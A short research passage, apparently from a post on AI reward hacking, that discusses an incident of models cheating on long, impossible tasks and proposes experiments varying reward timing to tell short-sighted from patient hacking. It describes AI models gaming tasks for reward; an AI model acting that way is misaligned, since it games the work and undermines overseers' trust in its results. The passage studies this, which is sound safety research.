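The incident combined long runs, impossible tasks and contact with other agents, so we can't tell from it how much the length of the runs contributed. More cheating on longer tasks also wouldn't necessarily mean that a model looks further ahead. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding an easy hack with each action and always uses the hack if it finds one. It will hack in about 18% of tasks with 20 actions and 87% of tasks with 200, even though it cares equally about later reward in both.

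A better comparison would keep the number of opportunities fixed and change only when each hack is rewarded. If a model takes hacks that are rewarded immediately but ignores equally easy ones that are rewarded 100 actions later, it is probably short-sighted. Moving the later reward into a separate episode would then test whether the model counts reward beyond the current episode. Researchers would have to make sure that the model understood when the later reward would arrive and expected to receive it, since a patient model that didn't expect it would also choose the immediate hack.
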